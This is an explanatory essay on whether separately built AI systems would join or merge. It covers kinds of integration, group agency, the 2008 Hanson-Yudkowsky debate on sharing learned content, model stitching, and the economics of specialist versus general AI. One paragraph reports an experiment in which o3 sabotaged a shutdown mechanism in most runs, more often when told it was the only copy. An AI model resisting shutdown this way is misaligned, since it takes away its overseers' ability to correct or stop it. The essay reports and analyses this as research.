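# Would AI systems built separately merge into one?

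## What it would mean for separate AI systems to become one

Companies, laboratories and governments mostly build artificial intelligence (AI) systems separately, each training its own and setting its own rules for them. These systems increasingly work together, because one can call on another over the internet. Integration means any such joining, from exchanging messages to sharing a neural network. Merger is integration so close that the parts no longer act, or can no longer run, as separate systems. Researchers disagree about whether integration will end in merger and about what a joined system could do.

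Suppose a retailer is choosing between two cities for a new shop, and a manager asks the company's own AI assistant which is better. The assistant gets rents and visitor numbers from a second firm's search agent and passes them to a third firm's coding model, which writes a program to compare the sites. The assistant then runs the program and drafts a page of advice. This could reasonably be called one system, because the manager dealt only with the assistant, or three, because the assistant used AI from two outside suppliers that the retailer has to pay. Which answer is better depends on why somebody is asking.

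A model is a trained neural network, and its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what it finds. A tool is a program that an agent can call for a fixed service, such as a calculator or a database. A component is any separately developed model, agent or tool that could become part of a larger system. An orchestrator is a program or model that splits a task, assigns the pieces to other components and combines the results. The retailer's assistant is both an agent and an orchestrator.

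Computer scientists studied such arrangements long before chatbots. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) defines a multi-agent system as a collection of autonomous agents that interact in a common environment and may cooperate or compete. It dates the first standards for communication between agents to 1996. The definition leaves open whether the collection is one thing.

Lawyers may not be able to leave open the question of how to count AIs. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household in 2030 whose Claude assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult a service built on GPT-7, a cluster of small Qwen models probes the router, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with all of them. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's network. The paper argues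 that no court can decide which AI actor did this until someone can say how many were involved.

### Five kinds of joining

Much of the difficulty lies in the word "one", which covers at least five different relations between systems.

| Kind of joining | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging messages through a protocol | The assistant asks another firm's search agent for rents | Cut the link. Does either side act differently? |
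| Working under one orchestrator | The assistant splits the job and assembles the report | Remove the orchestrator. Does the joint work stop? |
| Sharing weights | Two products run on one trained network | Retrain the network. Do both products change? |
| Sharing one set of goals | Two trading agents each count the other's profit as their own | Let one lose so that the other gains. Does either resist? |
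| Coming under one owner or authority | One company buys both suppliers | Can a single party switch them all off? |

None of these guarantees the others. The retailer's assistant exchanges messages with the search agent, but the two have different owners and different weights, and the search firm may have set up its agent to favour landlords who pay for placement. An orchestrator can work without an agent protocol, a published standard for how agents find each other, exchange messages or call tools. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that produces a financial report. Agent A has agent B find market news and company filings, agent C extract the revenue and income figures, and agent D run the trend analysis, after which A writes the summary. One programmer could connect all four with code written only for this job.

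Shared weights are the easiest thing to mistake for a merger. Thousands of conversations with the same chatbot run on one set of weights at once with no information passing between them, and two copies of a model may negotiate with each other, one for the buyer and one for the seller. Brand names are also an unreliable guide, since Alexa, as Arbel and colleagues point out, runs on a custom build of Claude. Developers can also combine the weights of two or more trained networks mathematically to make one network, which is called weight merging. This comes closest to merger in the strict sense, although the original networks remain as files that their holders can still run.

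Arbel and colleagues use a thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show how shared goals could make two agents one. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Now suppose that both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and only a penalty on both will work, so the law has to treat them as one. By this standard, a Claude and a GPT could form a single agent, while two copies of Claude could remain separate.

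There is a little evidence on how actual models treat the difference between themselves and their copies. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added to the prompt that the computer held the only copy of the model, resistance rose among the models that already showed it. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That inference is shaky, because Palisade reported the effect as consistent but comparatively small, and a model might respond to such a dramatic sentence for reasons unrelated to copies.

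AI systems can also share an owner without being joined in any other way. A holding company could buy the search firm and the coding firm and leave them with different weights, different customers and no link between them. At the largest scale, joining systems under one authority would produce a singleton, a world with one decision-making power at the top, whether a single AI or a tightly unified group. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent powers or AI systems persist. Agents in a multipolar world could still exchange messages constantly, and a singleton could run on thousands of unrelated models.

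The five can occur separately, but they may usually occur together. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run, and which would hold the money and computing power that the AIs need. They predict that the AIs in charge would give authority only to others that share their goals, because a mistake could cost them the firm's assets. Common ownership would then produce common goals. But this assumes that an AI can tell which others share its goals, which Arbel and colleagues consider a hard problem, since two instances may behave alike while pursuing different ends. They rely on bankruptcy to eliminate the A-corps whose AIs judge badly.

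### When a group counts as one agent

Goals raise a further problem, because a group might have goals that none of its members has. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential account of how this can happen. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) calls an entity an agent if it represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings in line with both. He thinks that firms, courts and states can literally meet these conditions. He argues that social scientists cannot explain what a firm or state does without ascribing aims to it, and that we have provisional grounds for believing a property is real when an explanation requires it.

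He does not count every group that acts together as an agent. Workers on strike act together, as do villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, but in such cases only the individuals are agents. The retailer's three systems are not a single agent either, since the manager's request explains everything they did together.

A firm can pursue what nobody in it wants. Suppose that three directors agree to launch a product only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and that each doubts a different one of these. All three would vote against the launch itself, but the board's rule is to vote on each condition and follow the result. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the firm launches a product that every director opposed. Its aim depends entirely on the directors' opinions and the voting rule, but nobody could infer it from their opinions about the launch. List concludes from formal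 results he obtained with Pettit that, in extreme cases, no member shares the group's attitude.

AI researchers have applied the account to machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the range of mental tasks people can do. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AGI agents could form group agents such as fully automated corporations. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents short of AGI could also form group agents, and they therefore take seriously the possibility of a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises the view of some philosophers who reject this account. They hold that collectives may have "aggregated" agency, which comes from their members, but never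 "conglomerated" agency, which would make the whole an agent in its own right.

We can avoid that dispute by asking only whether treating the group as one agent helps us predict its behavior. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this question into a formal test. It starts with a detailed causal model that includes every member, then builds a simpler one in which a single agent replaces several members. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model makes the same predictions as the detailed one, even after someone intervenes to change how the members behave.

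Their leading example is the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The actor chooses actions that maximise the critic's forecast of reward, and the critic adjusts itself only to make that forecast accurate. Neither part has reward as its objective, yet they prove, for a version with a single step, that the pair acts as one agent that maximises reward. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, parts whose way of acting stays fixed whatever the rest of the system does, as with a drawer full of pocket calculators, cannot form an agent except in a trivial sense.

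Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country may pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one set of preferences. When the countries used median voting, the average error was 0.142, against 1.248 for a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for everyone, the error was 5.077, worse than the baseline's 4.645. The researchers call this a toy model, but it illustrates a point that matters for orchestrators, which is that whether a group counts as one agent can depend on the rule that combines its members' choices.

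With language models the question is open to measurement. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of agents play a guessing game in which their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If everyone reacts to "too high" in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so success requires the agents to settle into different roles. One of Riedl's measures is

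S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

where V is the group's total error, Xₖ is the guess of agent k, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells us about another. A positive S means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than the members' separate contributions do when added up. (A negative S settles little, because members who duplicate one another drag the score down.)

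Groups with plain instructions showed strong coupling over time but little useful coordination. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. The agents' contributions complemented one another in pursuit of the target only when Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do. So a line in a prompt can make a group act somewhat more like a team, even when its members exchange no messages. However, all ten agents in each main experiment ran on GPT-4.1, and systems from rival developers may not coordinate as readily.

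### Whether a collection of specialists is an intelligence

A school of fish that dodges a predator may behave like one agent, but few people would call it generally intelligent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a demanding standard for intelligence that could be applied to joined AI systems. It distinguishes capability, which is success at particular tasks, from intelligence, which is the use of a few compact ideas to solve many problems efficiently. Its example of such an idea is the inverse-square law, which by analogy covers gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. A calculator contains many efficient procedures but cannot draw analogies between them or adapt one to a new purpose. Adding more calculators would do "more with more", whereas intelligence does "more with less". On this view, a network of specialized AI systems might outperform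 people at many tasks and still not be intelligent.

The philosopher Daniel Kilov replies that most people would fail the same test. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov 2026) collects evidence that expertise is narrow and brittle. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in recalling positions when the pieces are placed at random. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Garry Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess, but a month later only drew 3–3 with him when both players had computers to calculate for them. Kilov concludes that apparently flexible mastery is mostly a huge stock of separate patterns. He argues that if we call this intelligence in people, we must also call an "archipelago of experts" intelligent, even though it consists of millions of specialised modules,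 each supreme in its own domain, with no unifying principle and no shared way of representing the world.

The evidence for brittleness is plentiful, but one of Kilov's main exhibits can serve either side. Psychologists told people a story about a general who splits his army so that it can converge on a fortress from several directions, and then asked them how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. Without a hint, 3 of 15 people in one experiment found the matching solution. In another, where the experimenters told participants to use the story, everybody did. Kilov stresses how rarely people see an analogy unprompted. Krakauer and colleagues could answer that a single sentence was enough to unlock it, and a capacity to reorganise what one knows after brief instruction is just what they mean by intelligence. (Hints do not always suffice. In a study of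 mathematical problems that Kilov also cites, between 50 and 68 per cent succeeded even after the experimenters told them which numbers matched.)

The two sides differ mainly over the word "general". Kilov looks at how many tasks a system covers, while Krakauer and colleagues look at how little extra effort it needs to take on another. The archipelago picture also leaves out how joined AI systems would decide which of them receives each problem, since a new problem doesn't come labelled with the system that should handle it. In the retailer's case, the assistant acted as orchestrator and made that decision, so much of whatever generality the combined system had may have been in the assistant.

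A network could therefore be highly capable or not, regardless of how closely its parts are joined. This leaves three empirical questions: whether components built by different developers will be joined at all; if so, how closely, on a range from passing messages to merger; and what the whole will be able to do that its parts cannot.

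## The 2008 debate on whether AI systems can trade what they have learned

In late 2008 two bloggers argued over whether AI systems built by different projects would pool what they learned. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange and includes a transcript of a live debate they held in 2011.

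"Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden rise in one system's ability, over weeks or hours, that leaves it far smarter than anything else. He observed that most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that it would happen in one place. That disagreement depended largely on whether AIs could sell one another what they had learned. If they can, an advance made anywhere soon helps everyone, and separately built systems become parts of one economy. If they can't, whichever project gets ahead keeps its gains, uses them to get further ahead, and never needs to join with any other.

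### Why Yudkowsky expected each system to learn alone

Yudkowsky made his case on 3 December 2008 in a post called "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He was attacking a scenario that he attributed to Hanson, with the warning that he might have misunderstood it. In this scenario a large population of specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and improve quickly as a group although no member could do so alone. (Hanson actually thought it slightly more likely that the first machine intelligences would be emulations of human brains, scanned and run on computers.)

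Yudkowsky began by noting that someone writing a new chess program at the time could get a database of past games, but could not buy, in ready-to-use form, what another program had learned from those games. He called this missing product "cognitive content".

To explain why nobody sold what AI systems had learned, Yudkowsky imagined two AIs with the same source code that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. The concepts do the same job, but each AI stores its concept differently, so neither can read the other's. The two could work out a common language by looking at the same apple at the same time, but somebody would have to design that language for the purpose. Trading would be much harder between AIs of different designs. Yudkowsky had seen the designs presented at conferences on general AI and found it hard to imagine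 any two of them trading directly.

Importing knowledge would therefore take a lot of work. Learning it again takes less if the examples are available and computing power is cheap, so a programmer will normally give the new system the raw examples and let it do all the learning itself. Yudkowsky also thought that sharing would at first get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, and that they might not get past this stage before the explosion began.

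He applied the same reasoning to improvements in the programs themselves. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI written differently. A few general methods might spread, but only among AIs able to understand and install them. Such AIs could already do AI research, so Yudkowsky expected the explosion to start before a market in improvements could form. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average and keeps growing if each releases 1.0006. Whichever project first crossed the corresponding threshold would keep the compounding gains for itself.

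He allowed some exceptions. Programmers could build a family of similar AIs specifically to exchange knowledge, and translation would probably not delay a superintelligence for long. But he argued that trade between AIs would not rescue humanity, even if Hanson was right that it would occur. The human brain is undocumented and nobody can install new code in it, so people might get none of the benefit, like a country that cannot adopt new technology and in which no one can invest.

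### Why Hanson expected a common stock of knowledge

Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins" that most technologies show this kind of variety when they are young. Inventors once tried steam cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. When people start using a technology seriously, they learn what works and benefit from using what others use, so most designs converge and the rest become marginal. He added that visionaries can tolerate incompatible systems, but firms that sell software try much harder to match standards.

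Hanson then divided any system into its architecture, the few features on which everything else depends, and its content, the many small parts that builders can add or replace one at a time. He thought intelligence depended mostly on content, which included anything that helps a system direct its attention well, not just facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. Cells, ecosystems and developed economies all need plenty of content, and nobody could build one from a good design alone. A lone project would have to produce all its content itself, while developers with common standards could each use what the others had made. He therefore expected the developers who shared to beat the lone project, and growth to be spread across the whole group.

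An earlier post by Hanson used Douglas Engelbart as a historical case. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and he planned to use each improved tool to build better ones, much as Yudkowsky's AI would. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that each of Engelbart's improvements did too little to help make the next one.

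Hanson also quantified the rival view by imagining a project that finds twenty deep insights into architecture, each of which doubles its effectiveness and gives it just enough power to find the next. The total gain is 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson thought that even this would be nowhere near enough, and he saw no sign in AI research of such a dense series of insights. He saw researchers endlessly rearranging a few old designs in systems that had far too little content.

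This is why Hanson admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense by hand. Lenat's staff entered facts in a logical notation, so that "Bob works as an engineer" became a relation between two entries, and a program drew conclusions from them. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. Lenat concluded from it that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so people would have to supply knowledge until the system could read and ask questions for itself. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described Cyc as a resource that many programs could share. Hanson expected that if knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, translating it where necessary.

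Yudkowsky thought that Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc would have only a web of meaningless tokens and perhaps a little mathematics. Hanson objected that the same treatment would stop a person from holding a conversation.

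### How the predictions fared

Neither man gave dates or probabilities for most of his claims. Yudkowsky's view implied an AI industry in which designs would remain incompatible, improvements would stay in the project that made them, and each new system would learn from raw examples. Hanson's view implied that designs would converge, developers would build on a common store of knowledge, and no project would get far ahead of the rest.

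In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post, 1a3orn (2023) scored each prediction in the debate by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before brain emulations. Hanson won on the importance of computing power, since Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. 1a3orn also gave Hanson both questions about sharing, and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall.

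It is hard to dispute that AI designs have converged. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, and most are versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. An improvement to the transformer can help any laboratory that learns of it, in work on speech, images and text. Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay where they were made, although by the time of the book he accepted that chess programs had gained from shared techniques.

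Cyc counts against Hanson, since language models don't need it. By 2011 Hanson himself acknowledged that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) questioned Yudkowsky's record a year before the LessWrong scoring. In the comments, Zack M. Davis recalled a more specific prediction of Hanson's, that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Davis thought that language models had falsified this prediction, and that they probably also counted against Hanson's remark that it was "pure fantasy" to get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture.

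Language models do learn from raw data, but that data consisted of books, websites and computer code, which hold a large share of what people have worked out over centuries. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models did inherit it, without anyone having to translate it into logic first. 1a3orn points out that Google's report on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson called this very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content.

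The size of AI projects also bears on who was right. In a comment on Jotto999's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI development had become a billion-dollar affair, and that nine people taking over the world with it looked even less likely than in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. Projects on that scale depend on investors, suppliers and customers, which fits Hanson's picture better. But a large project can still get far ahead of its rivals, and we can't infer from its size how much it learns from them.

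### The quarrel over who won on sharing

1a3orn called Hanson the "clear winner" on whether AIs could exchange what they had learned. Developers routinely reused the internal representations of Google's language model BERT for new tasks, and adapted language models to handle images. They could even average the weights of two related image generators and get a sensible result. 1a3orn conceded that the AIs were not trading what they had learned, but thought their human developers were trading it all the time.

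Some readers disagreed. One had expected the opposite verdict, because a developer could train one language model on another's outputs but had no practical way to transfer knowledge directly between the models' internals. Another sided with Yudkowsky on this point, arguing that companies mostly retrain their systems and reuse very little.

Much of the argument that followed was about averaging. A neural network has no fixed place for any concept. If two networks begin training from different random weights, one may represent apples in its seventh unit and the other in its two-hundredth, and averaging them unit by unit will mix apples with something unrelated. Real networks spread a concept over many units, which makes the problem worse. Averaging can work when two networks begin as copies of one trained network, because they tend to keep their concepts in matching places. A reader who defended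 1a3orn cited successes with both language and image models, but agreed that the networks needed the same starting point and the same early training. The critic replied that this ruled out the vast majority of large language models. Yudkowsky's story about the apple is still fairly accurate on this point.

But knowledge can also pass between systems in other ways. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which transfers ability without any exchange of weights. By 2023 hobbyists were training versions of Meta's LLaMA on text written by GPT-4. Developers can also connect two trained networks without changing either, by training a small connecting piece that translates the internal state of one into something the other can use. Researchers had done this mainly to join language models to image models.

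Later experiments suggest that language models are less foreign to one another than Yudkowsky expected. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, translated between language models of different sizes using maps of the form

h_B ≈ W h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the internal states of models A and B, W is a matrix and b is a vector. So simple a formula can work only if the two models arrange their concepts in similar ways. Chen and colleagues used it to move sparse autoencoders, which are tools for picking out separate features in a model's internal state, from smaller models to larger ones, and this saved computing power. The thoughts of two models may be in different languages, but the dictionary can be short.

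*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) has models exchange internal states instead of text. On coordination games and reasoning tests, these models did up to 27 per cent better than models that exchanged text, with less than a quarter of the computation. But even when two models' states match closely, one may not be able to use what the other sends. The method also requires access to the internals of both models, which rival companies don't normally give each other.

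One reader suggested that developers rarely combined two language models simply because the models had been trained on much the same text, so combining them would add little. A fair test would need models that had learned different things. A sceptic imagined one model trained on text that mentions fact X but not fact Y, and another trained on text that mentions Y but not X, and doubted that anyone could easily share both facts between them. Somebody else imagined joining an English-only model to a Japanese-only one, and weakly expected that they could be turned into a translator by a connecting piece that needed less than 1 per cent as much training as the original models.

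Ordinary human language may matter more than any of these methods. Yudkowsky had thought it would take an immense amount of work just to create a language in which two AIs of different design could tell each other facts. Language models didn't need that work because they learned from human writing. In the retailer's case, the search agent can report rents to the assistant in English, regardless of who built them. This transfers conclusions from one system to another, but not the skill that produced them.

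### Which kinds of sharing happened

The readers disagreed partly because they were scoring different predictions. "Sharing" can refer to data, code, outputs or weights, and laboratories treat these differently.

| What could pass between laboratories | Position in 2026 | Whose view it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Laboratories train on much of the same public text, but keep private collections and their recipes for mixing them | Both |
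| Designs and code | The basic designs and many software tools are public, while companies often keep their newest methods secret | Mostly Hanson's |
| Outputs | Paying users can collect them, although companies commonly forbid their use to train competing models | Mostly Hanson's |
| Weights | Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs, but the makers of the leading closed models do not | Divided |

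A firm that builds a product on published weights imports learned content wholesale, which Yudkowsky thought hardly anyone would bother to do. A laboratory that trains a new model from scratch on public text does almost exactly what he predicted, but not for the reason he gave. He expected translating learned content between systems to be hard and relearning it to be easy. But training a frontier model from scratch has turned out to be extremely expensive, and a laboratory might well use a competitor's weights if it could get them. The main obstacles are secrecy and law. Hanson had listed legal barriers among the factors that could keep competitors from sharing.

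Hanson had also written, in a comment on somebody else's failed predictions, that scoring forecasts requires a probability for each item and a second forecast of the same things for comparison. His dispute with Yudkowsky supplied the second forecast but no probabilities, and neither man said what would count as sharing. A prediction that by 2025 most leading laboratories would start their new models from a competitor's trained network would have failed, while a prediction that most would use the same basic design would have come true. One reader of 1a3orn's review remarked that when people seriously dispute how a prediction turned out, it may have been astrology all along. That is a fair description of the question about sharing, though it seems harsh on the debate as a whole, which raised the right question fifteen years early.

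Even if Hanson is right about sharing, growth could still be local, because copying takes time. Suppose the leading project's ability doubles every D months and its rivals match each advance after L months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). If ability doubles every two years and copying takes six months, that factor is only about 1.2. If ability doubles every month and copying still takes six months, it is 64. Yudkowsky's foom would last weeks or hours, which is too short for a competitor to read a paper and train a new network. Rivals could keep up only if AIs passed improvements to one another directly, and there is less evidence for that kind of trade than for any other.

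## Economic arguments for joined specialists and for one general system

AI systems that cannot pass on what they have learned can still sell one another their work. A retailer's assistant, for example, may need only a list of rents from another system, at an acceptable price, and some reason to trust the list. So whether separately built systems join up depends partly on whether buying from several specialists is cheaper than using one system that does everything.

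### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is a book-length case for specialists, published just before large language models became useful. K. Eric Drexler wrote it for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in answer to people who equated advanced AI with a single powerful agent. He observed that companies mostly sold AI as services, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search, and he expected such services to expand to cover practically every task. He called the result "comprehensive AI services".

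A service, as LessWrong defines it, delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need a lot of knowledge about chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, but long-term planning would not help it do so.

Drexler argued that bounded services could together provide general ability, because one of those services would be building new ones. If AI can gradually automate all human work, it can gradually automate AI research, since that is also human work. A customer with an unusual need would describe it to development systems, which would suggest a design, build it, test it and monitor it in use. No single system would need every skill. A translation system, for example, wouldn't need to be able to do AI research.

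Drexler also relied on the division of labour. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. These specialists can train separately and at the same time, because little of what one group learns helps the others, and whoever coordinates them needs only a small part of what each knows. Drexler thought that a single AI doing all these jobs would have to reproduce the departments internally, where nobody could see them. He cited a 2017 translation network that used a mixture of experts, a design in which a router chooses which of many sub-networks handle each input. The sub-networks shared the same design but came to specialise in different features of language during training. This is good evidence that dividing labour is useful, but the researchers trained the whole network together, so it doesn't show whether the parts need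 different builders.

Something still has to send each task to the right specialist, and Kilov's account of an archipelago of experts doesn't explain how. Drexler pictured a map on which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers an area. A neural network can turn a request into a list of numbers that give its position on the map, and a search then finds the nearest service. Alibaba was already using such a search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. If no service covers a task, a slower and more expensive development service creates one.

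A collection of capable systems does not need anyone in charge, and Drexler saw very little reason to believe it must behave as one agent. A program that always gives the same output for the same input cannot bargain with its neighbours. Some services would compete, and others would be built to criticise their rivals' proposals. A customer could consult one service and then its competitor, which would make no sense if they were a single agent. Drexler accepted that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He also expected somebody to build a fully general agent eventually, unless others actively prevented it, but thought it would offer buyers little that they could not already get.

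### A patchwork of cheap specialists

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated this line of thought in December 2025. Drexler had mostly described services that developers design and test for a purpose. The DeepMind researchers were more concerned that a patchwork AGI could form without a plan, and perhaps without anyone noticing, as agents from many sources start to use one another.

The economic argument for joined specialists is about price. A frontier model is a one-size-fits-all product that costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, a specialised model may still cost slightly less. Buyers therefore support many narrow agents, and much of the progress comes from better ways of sending each job to the right one. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents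 in which people mainly direct and check the work.

Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents that together produce a financial report. Dividing the work this way saves money because the agent that extracts figures from company filings doesn't need a model that can also do advanced physics. But they present the example as one of ability, since none of the four could produce the report alone. That argument is now badly out of date. Google's Deep Research already searches the web repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and writes a report, with no human supervision of the steps in between. Their DeepMind paper also put the limit for most models at software tasks that take a person under three hours, whereas the strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single systems become able to do more alone, the case for a patchwork of specialists rests increasingly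 on cost.

Specialist agents can run the same model. Much of an agent's skill comes from its scaffolding, the surrounding program that sets its steps and supplies its tools. Scaffolding built for tax returns may make an agent better at tax and worse at everything else, so two agents with identical weights can have complementary skills. People could also be parts of a patchwork, if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs or physical work.

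According to Tomašev and colleagues, how closely connected such a network becomes depends on transaction costs, the costs of finding, agreeing with, checking and paying a partner instead of doing the work oneself. If deploying agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later. If common standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, the network could become dense very quickly, though they don't say when. Electricity and computers both took a long time to bring economic gains, because firms had to reorganise first and productivity suffered while they did. Making a dense network capable is also a large step, since extra connections help only if tasks reach agents that do them well.

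In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence has always been social. They point out that language, writing and bureaucracy let groups know more than any one member. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not understand what the accounts did for the economy. They expect AI to develop the same way, with billions of people and eventually trillions of agents forming an intelligence that grows "like a city".

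Their most interesting evidence comes from single models. They report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through hard problems by simulating a debate, questioning and correcting their own reasoning from different points of view. Nobody trained the models to do this. A model's reasoning becomes more conversational even when developers reward it only for correct answers. In the researchers' experiments, this style of reasoning accounted for part of the models' advantage on hard problems.

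This shows that argument is useful, but it may weaken the case for separate systems, because the whole debate took place in one network, with one set of weights and one owner. A buyer who can get every side of an argument from one model has less reason to pay for several. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies subtasks and then recombine the results, and a single company could supply all of those copies.

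### Why firms exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is expensive. A publisher could buy each hour of editing from whoever offered the best price that morning, but somebody would have to discover the prices, negotiate the contracts and enforce them. Inside a firm, a manager tells an employee what to do. According to a summary by the business school IMD (2026), a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out through the market.

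Oliver Williamson later asked which transactions belong inside a firm. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), which applies his work to business software, lists three factors: how often the transaction recurs, how hard it is to specify and monitor, and how much the parties must invest in things useless elsewhere. The retailer can safely buy a list of rents from a stranger. But if it spends two years adapting its records to one supplier's agent, that supplier can raise its prices, and the retailer might have done better to build the agent itself.

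Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, observe that AI agents could very cheaply do the work that creates these costs, such as learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. They expect large changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies the argument to companies that sell a complete AI product to one profession, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the complete product because connecting the components themselves cost more than the seller's markup. If an agent can connect them, customers will pay only for the parts that are hard for the agent to assemble.

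A shared protocol makes connecting components cheaper because it requires fewer links. If each of n components needs a custom link to every other, n(n − 1)/2 links have to be built. If all of them use one protocol, n connections are enough. For 20 components, that is 20 instead of 190. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) makes this point but adds that the cost of verification grows with the number of tasks. A protocol can deliver data to an assistant, but it can't verify that the data are correct. As connecting gets cheaper, checking is likely to make up more of the remaining cost.

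As an example with invented prices, suppose a retailer wants a report on a possible site. A general model costs $9, and somebody has to check only the finished report. Three specialists from different firms cost $5 in total, plus $1 to find and pay them, and somebody has to check the work of each. The specialists are therefore cheaper only if the extra checking costs less than $3.

| Cost of one report | General model | Three specialists |
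|---|---|---|
| Price of the work | $9 | $5 |
| Finding and paying suppliers | $0 | $1 |
| Number of checks | 1 | 3 |
| Total if a check costs $2 | $11 | $12 |
| Total if a check costs $1 | $10 | $9 |

The retailer should use the general model when a check costs $2 and the specialists when it costs $1, even though none of the AI systems has improved at the job. The two options cost the same at $1.50 per check.

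Now suppose one company buys all three specialists. It no longer has to find and pay suppliers, and because it can see each system's records, it needs to check only the final report. But running a bigger company adds $4 of management to each report. When a check costs $2, the combined company can produce the report for $11, which is $1 less than the separate specialists. When a check costs $1, the combined company's cost falls to $10, but the separate specialists can produce the report for $9, so cheaper checking has removed the reason to combine. If AI then halves the cost of management to $2, the combined company's cost falls to $8, which is again $1 less than the specialists.

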